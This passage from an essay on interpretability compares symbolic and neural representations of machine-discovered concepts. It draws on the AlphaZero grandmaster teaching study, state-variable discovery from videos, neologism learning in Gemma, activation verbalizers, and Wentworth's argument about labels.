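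AI could do much of the explaining, but its record is uneven. According to McBurnett, Tao finds that AI-written mathematics tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. This description fits a book that opens by explaining that any number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. The mathematician Pavel Etingof and the historian Slava Gerovitch are more hopeful. They imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can use, with mathematicians interpreting it.

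De Toffoli and Duede would not call a proof a solution until this work succeeds, while Tao would treat this work as the next stage after a valid proof. Both positions assume that an intelligible proof exists, which logic does not guarantee. Some theorems may have no proof short enough for people to follow, even as a team. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't yet look like one of them, since its first proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days.

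## What neural representations offer in the same situation

Mathematicians struggled to understand the Riemann proof even though everything in it has an explicit definition. The concepts inside a neural network have no such definitions, but people have still learned from networks whose concepts they had no words for, mostly by studying examples of what the networks do.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

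AlphaZero, a system related to AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players don't have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and other lines that it rates lower. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each unit in a layer of the network. A position's score is the inner product (f9) of these weights and the units' activity. The weights had to score the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step t:

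$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here z⁺ is the layer's activity in the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity in the rejected one. In a layer with only three units, z⁺ might be (2, 5, 1) and z⁻ might be (2, 3, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) satisfy the inequality because they give scores of 5 and 3, but the weights (0, 0, 1) fail because they give 1 and 4. The method also keeps the total size of the weights small, so that a concept contains little irrelevant information. All-zero weights would also satisfy the inequality, so a useful search has to exclude them. One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 units.

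Most of the resulting lists were useless. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version. This student trained on positions that illustrated the concept, then was tested on new ones. It learned more from the illustrative positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

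The next filter, for novelty, kept concepts only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct them better than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than two in a hundred candidates passed both filters. But the novelty score compares games, not what players know, so a grandmaster could already be familiar with an idea that scores as novel because it rarely appears in human games.

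All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

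| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which Schut and colleagues report as statistically significant with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3 across concepts. The result is therefore less certain than it appears.

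The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero puzzles, so it can't show whether AlphaZero meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general.

One concept, illustrated by two puzzles, shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. In the first puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which invites Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has advanced and weakened the king's defences. This makes it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, although players normally value a queen at nine points and the other two pieces at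 six in total. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be losing. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn close to White's own king.

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats for long-term goals, but they admit that exactly what the two puzzles have in common may not be clear. The grandmaster seems to have learned part of a concept that nobody could state precisely, unlike the students of the fictitious chemistry, who could state a rule without knowing what it was about.

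Some evidence suggests that strong play depends on representations that match human ones poorly. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. It detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. A low score shows that the method didn't find the human concept in a layer, but it doesn't show whether the layer contains some other concept that a person could learn.

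### Variables found in videos

Chess players know the pieces and how they move, but people working in a new science may not even know which quantities to measure. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave their program only videos of physical systems, from elastic double pendulums to flames. The program had to work out how many state variables each system has and what they might be. State variables are numbers that together describe a system completely at a given moment, without redundancy. For a simple pendulum, they can be the angle and the angular velocity.

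*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a later method of this kind. One network compresses two consecutive video frames into a list of numbers and uses the list to predict the next two frames. An algorithm then estimates the smallest number of variables that could describe the system, and a second network compresses the list to that length.

This automates some of the work that Chalmers and colleagues accused BACON's developers of doing by hand. But nothing in the procedure makes the variables match the ones a physicist would choose. Suppose a pendulum's angle is 3 and its speed is 1, in convenient units. A network could store these two numbers, or their sum and difference, 4 and 2. The second pair contains the same information, because half of 4 + 2 is 3 and half of 4 − 2 is 1. The network could predict the next frame equally well from either pair, but the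 second has no everyday meaning.

The 2024 method also makes the variables change smoothly over time. This rules out some scrambled encodings, but not the sum and difference of the angle and speed, which change just as smoothly as the angle and speed themselves. A physicist could find the conversion for a pendulum by comparing the network's variables with the familiar ones, but a flame has no equally short textbook list of variables to compare against.

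Even so, scientists can use the estimated number of variables without interpreting any of them. If the estimate is right, they know how many independent quantities to look for.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters finished the study without a name for what they had learned, which would make it hard to discuss with other players. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such concepts, and also words for teaching human concepts to machines. They think a good word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative, which places it between a network's exact calculations and a vague remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material".

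They also hope that new words will keep people from mistaking a machine's concept for a familiar one. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded people that the unit might differ from human ideas of sentiment, much as "blen" avoids suggesting that f23 is the range.

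Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe a machine's concepts at greater length in existing words, but they point out how awkward it would be to describe a house every time instead of using the word. Library learning rests on the same argument. But a word like "house" is useful because people already know what it refers to, and coining a word for a machine's concept doesn't give them that knowledge.

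The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, using examples of the answers the word should produce.

In an early experiment, researchers asked a model to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten attempts 69% of the time. The model strongly favoured 5 and 7, and would have found it only about 20% of the time after 100 attempts. A new word that meant roughly "different from your previous answer" greatly improved its chances.

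The researchers used that word to teach a human concept to a machine. They also tried the reverse, training a word to stand for whatever the model rated as a good answer. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, the model refused to give one, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. This revealed something about the model's preferences, but people could already describe it with the word "refusal".

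In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts. They also asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, what each new word meant. To check each description, they put it into prompts in place of the word and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

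| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words, but a description can pass this test without being accurate. The word for wrong answers came from examples of deliberately incorrect answers. Its description, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's replies, recommended random words, strings of characters, misspellings and refusals. Those answers would also count as wrong, so the description scored even higher than the word, although a person who read it would learn a different concept.

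The test also measures what a description means to a model, which may differ from what it means to a person. In an earlier trial, Gemma had offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms". They may help people control a model, but "lack" doesn't explain anything to an English speaker.

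*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with ordinary instructions. A new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap between normal behaviour and the training examples, and an English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better (85.7% against 69.2%). A new word therefore had little advantage where people could already say what they wanted.

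New words should also combine with one another. Park and colleagues trained two words separately, and when they used both in the same prompt, the effect of the word for children's answers fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success when they trained three words together on examples that included combinations. One of the three stood for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a property that is hard to describe in English. With the new word, the model produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it saw five examples in its prompt instead. Of all these tests, this one came closest to testing a concept without a human name, but it measured whether the model could follow the word, not whether people understood it.

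### Asking a network what it represents

Some models can't describe a learned word even when they use it well. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained new tokens to help a model find objects in images. When the researchers asked what the tokens meant, the model usually treated them as the blank space their training had started from. Comparing the model's descriptions of images with and without the tokens revealed more about their meaning, because the tokens led it to mention distinguishing details it otherwise left out.

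Another approach is to train a "verbalizer", a language model that puts a network's internal activity into words. The usual objection is that a verbalizer can guess at the text the network is reading without using the activity. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this with twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers' explanations stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the prompts that asked for the secret never contained it.

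*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used arithmetic on activations, the kind of calculation in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give something close to "queen". The verbalizers often named the target word and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. Control analyses indicated that they weren't just working from the input words, but at some later positions in the prompt this held only for the largest model.

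These results suggest that verbalizers can read real information from a network. But "queen" and the secret words (moon, ship and snow) are all ordinary English. If a concept has no name, a verbalizer has the same difficulty as AutoDoc, and researchers would have no correct word to check its answer against.

### How the two kinds of representation compare

AlphaZero's concepts technically have definitions too, but expanding one means tracing all of the network's calculations, with no intermediate terms that a person could learn. A library provides such terms, and this advantage remains even when readers recognise nothing, as the trials with logic programs showed for short definitions. The advantage shrinks as the library's layers accumulate.

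Exact checking depends much less on the reader. The definition of f23 is enough to prove, for every possible list, when it equals the range. If a large network had learned to calculate f23, people could test it on a million lists and still not know how it would behave on the next one. But whichever form the concept is in, only experiments can show whether f23 measures anything important about an instrument.

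A library is also already divided into functions, so a reader can take one out, run it separately or replace it. Schut and colleagues had to search for their concepts and discard nearly all the candidates, and they could find only concepts that took the form of a weighted sum. But clear boundaries are less helpful when they are in awkward places, as with f6, a perfectly separable function that hardly anyone would want.

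Networks have done best at teaching by example. The grandmasters improved at concepts that nobody could define. In the fictitious chemistry, by contrast, written rules helped students far more than examples did. The two results are hard to compare, because the chess players were world champions and saw AlphaZero's best continuations as well as its answers. Programs can provide examples too, since anyone can run f23 on as many lists as they like. People could then study both the examples and the definition, which might work better than either alone.

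Networks have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what the primitives should be. They can start from pixels, whereas DreamCoder and BACON needed people to supply variables. But the variables they learn may mean nothing to anyone. If a program-writing system then used these variables as primitives, people could still check exactly how its programs combine them, but not what the variables stand for.

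### Whether symbolic models are really easier to interpret

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks people overestimate the advantage of symbols. His example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and a garden sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to interpret, but the mathematics doesn't use them, and the same structure could describe how temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. With random strings as labels, the diagram would look much less clear.

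Wentworth thinks that interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, so checking whether a variable called "tree" tracks trees is as hard as checking whether a unit in a neural network does. He suggests that unlabelled networks have an advantage because people can easily see that they don't understand them, whereas a label like "sprinkler" can lead people to think they understand when they don't.

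The evidence supports Wentworth on labels. A name such as "range" can mislead people about f23, and the laws that DreamCoder and BACON rediscovered were easy to read largely because people knew what the variables meant. But readers can still learn something from a definition without its labels. The Osnabrück students could apply rules about q1 and q2, which referred to nothing real. Wentworth could reply that they hadn't interpreted the rules, which is true by his definition. His argument applies much less to how an abstraction works than to what it refers to.

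A commenter who works on probabilistic programming, which expresses models as programs that handle uncertainty, made a similar distinction between interpretable structure and interpretable names. They argued that most learned programs have an interpretable structure because people design the space of possible programs to be meaningful. Their examples included a system that builds handwritten characters and another that describes data over time by its trends, repeating cycles and sudden changes. They also expected language models to help with names.

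DreamCoder's physics library fits this argument well, because people chose its primitives and its problems. But people can only design a meaningful space if they know what would be meaningful. Two of DreamCoder's routines were hard to name even in the drawing experiment, where people did know this. Designers would know less in a domain that nobody understands, and AutoDoc's mistakes with polygon functions suggest that automatic naming can't fully make up for that.

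Steven Byrnes, another commenter, agreed that programs would be easier to interpret than neural networks but thought both could be hopeless to interpret at a large enough scale. He imagined a learned model of the whole world, containing everything from the usual colour of tyres to hunches about which inequality to try in a proof. It might be a billion times more complicated than a model of handwriting. He also asked how anyone could automatically attach English labels to the intuitions of the physicist Edward Witten, or to those of Martin Luther King writing a speech.

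The commenter answered that people already use large symbolic models that no individual fully understands, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator. These examples show that size alone doesn't make a symbolic model unreadable. But people wrote all three and could choose parts that made sense to them. The commenter conceded that program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, was still far from matching people's ability to build such models.

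Alpöge's proof is a better test of Byrnes's worry, because a machine wrote most of it. The proof was too long for its readers to follow, as Byrnes would have predicted. But its symbolic form let Sernau's team replace nearly all of it and confirm that the theorems still held. Nobody has done anything comparable with a large neural network. Mathematicians could also state the proof's conclusion in advance, which might not be possible with a model of the whole world.

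Byrnes was probably right to doubt that labels would scale, since Schut and colleagues couldn't find an adequate label for AlphaZero's concept even in chess, which has fixed rules and centuries of vocabulary. But the grandmasters in the study improved without any labels. Experts may be able to pass on some intuitions through well-chosen examples, as they do with human students, although somebody would still have to find the examples and a learner who was ready for them.

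A later review of Wentworth's post suggests comparing models by their number of unlabelled parts. A symbolic model with five is clearly easier to interpret than a network with 5,000, but if the symbolic model has a trillion and the network a quadrillion, people probably can't interpret either. Another reader replied that symbolic models stay small only when people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model, or when the data is too noisy to support a more complicated one.

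The dark matter formula is a partial counterexample. Nobody knew its form beforehand, and it needed only seven constants. But cosmologists had supplied the masses and positions. If a system also had to invent its own variables, it might need nearly as many unlabelled parts as a network, and readers would mainly be able to check and rearrange those parts.
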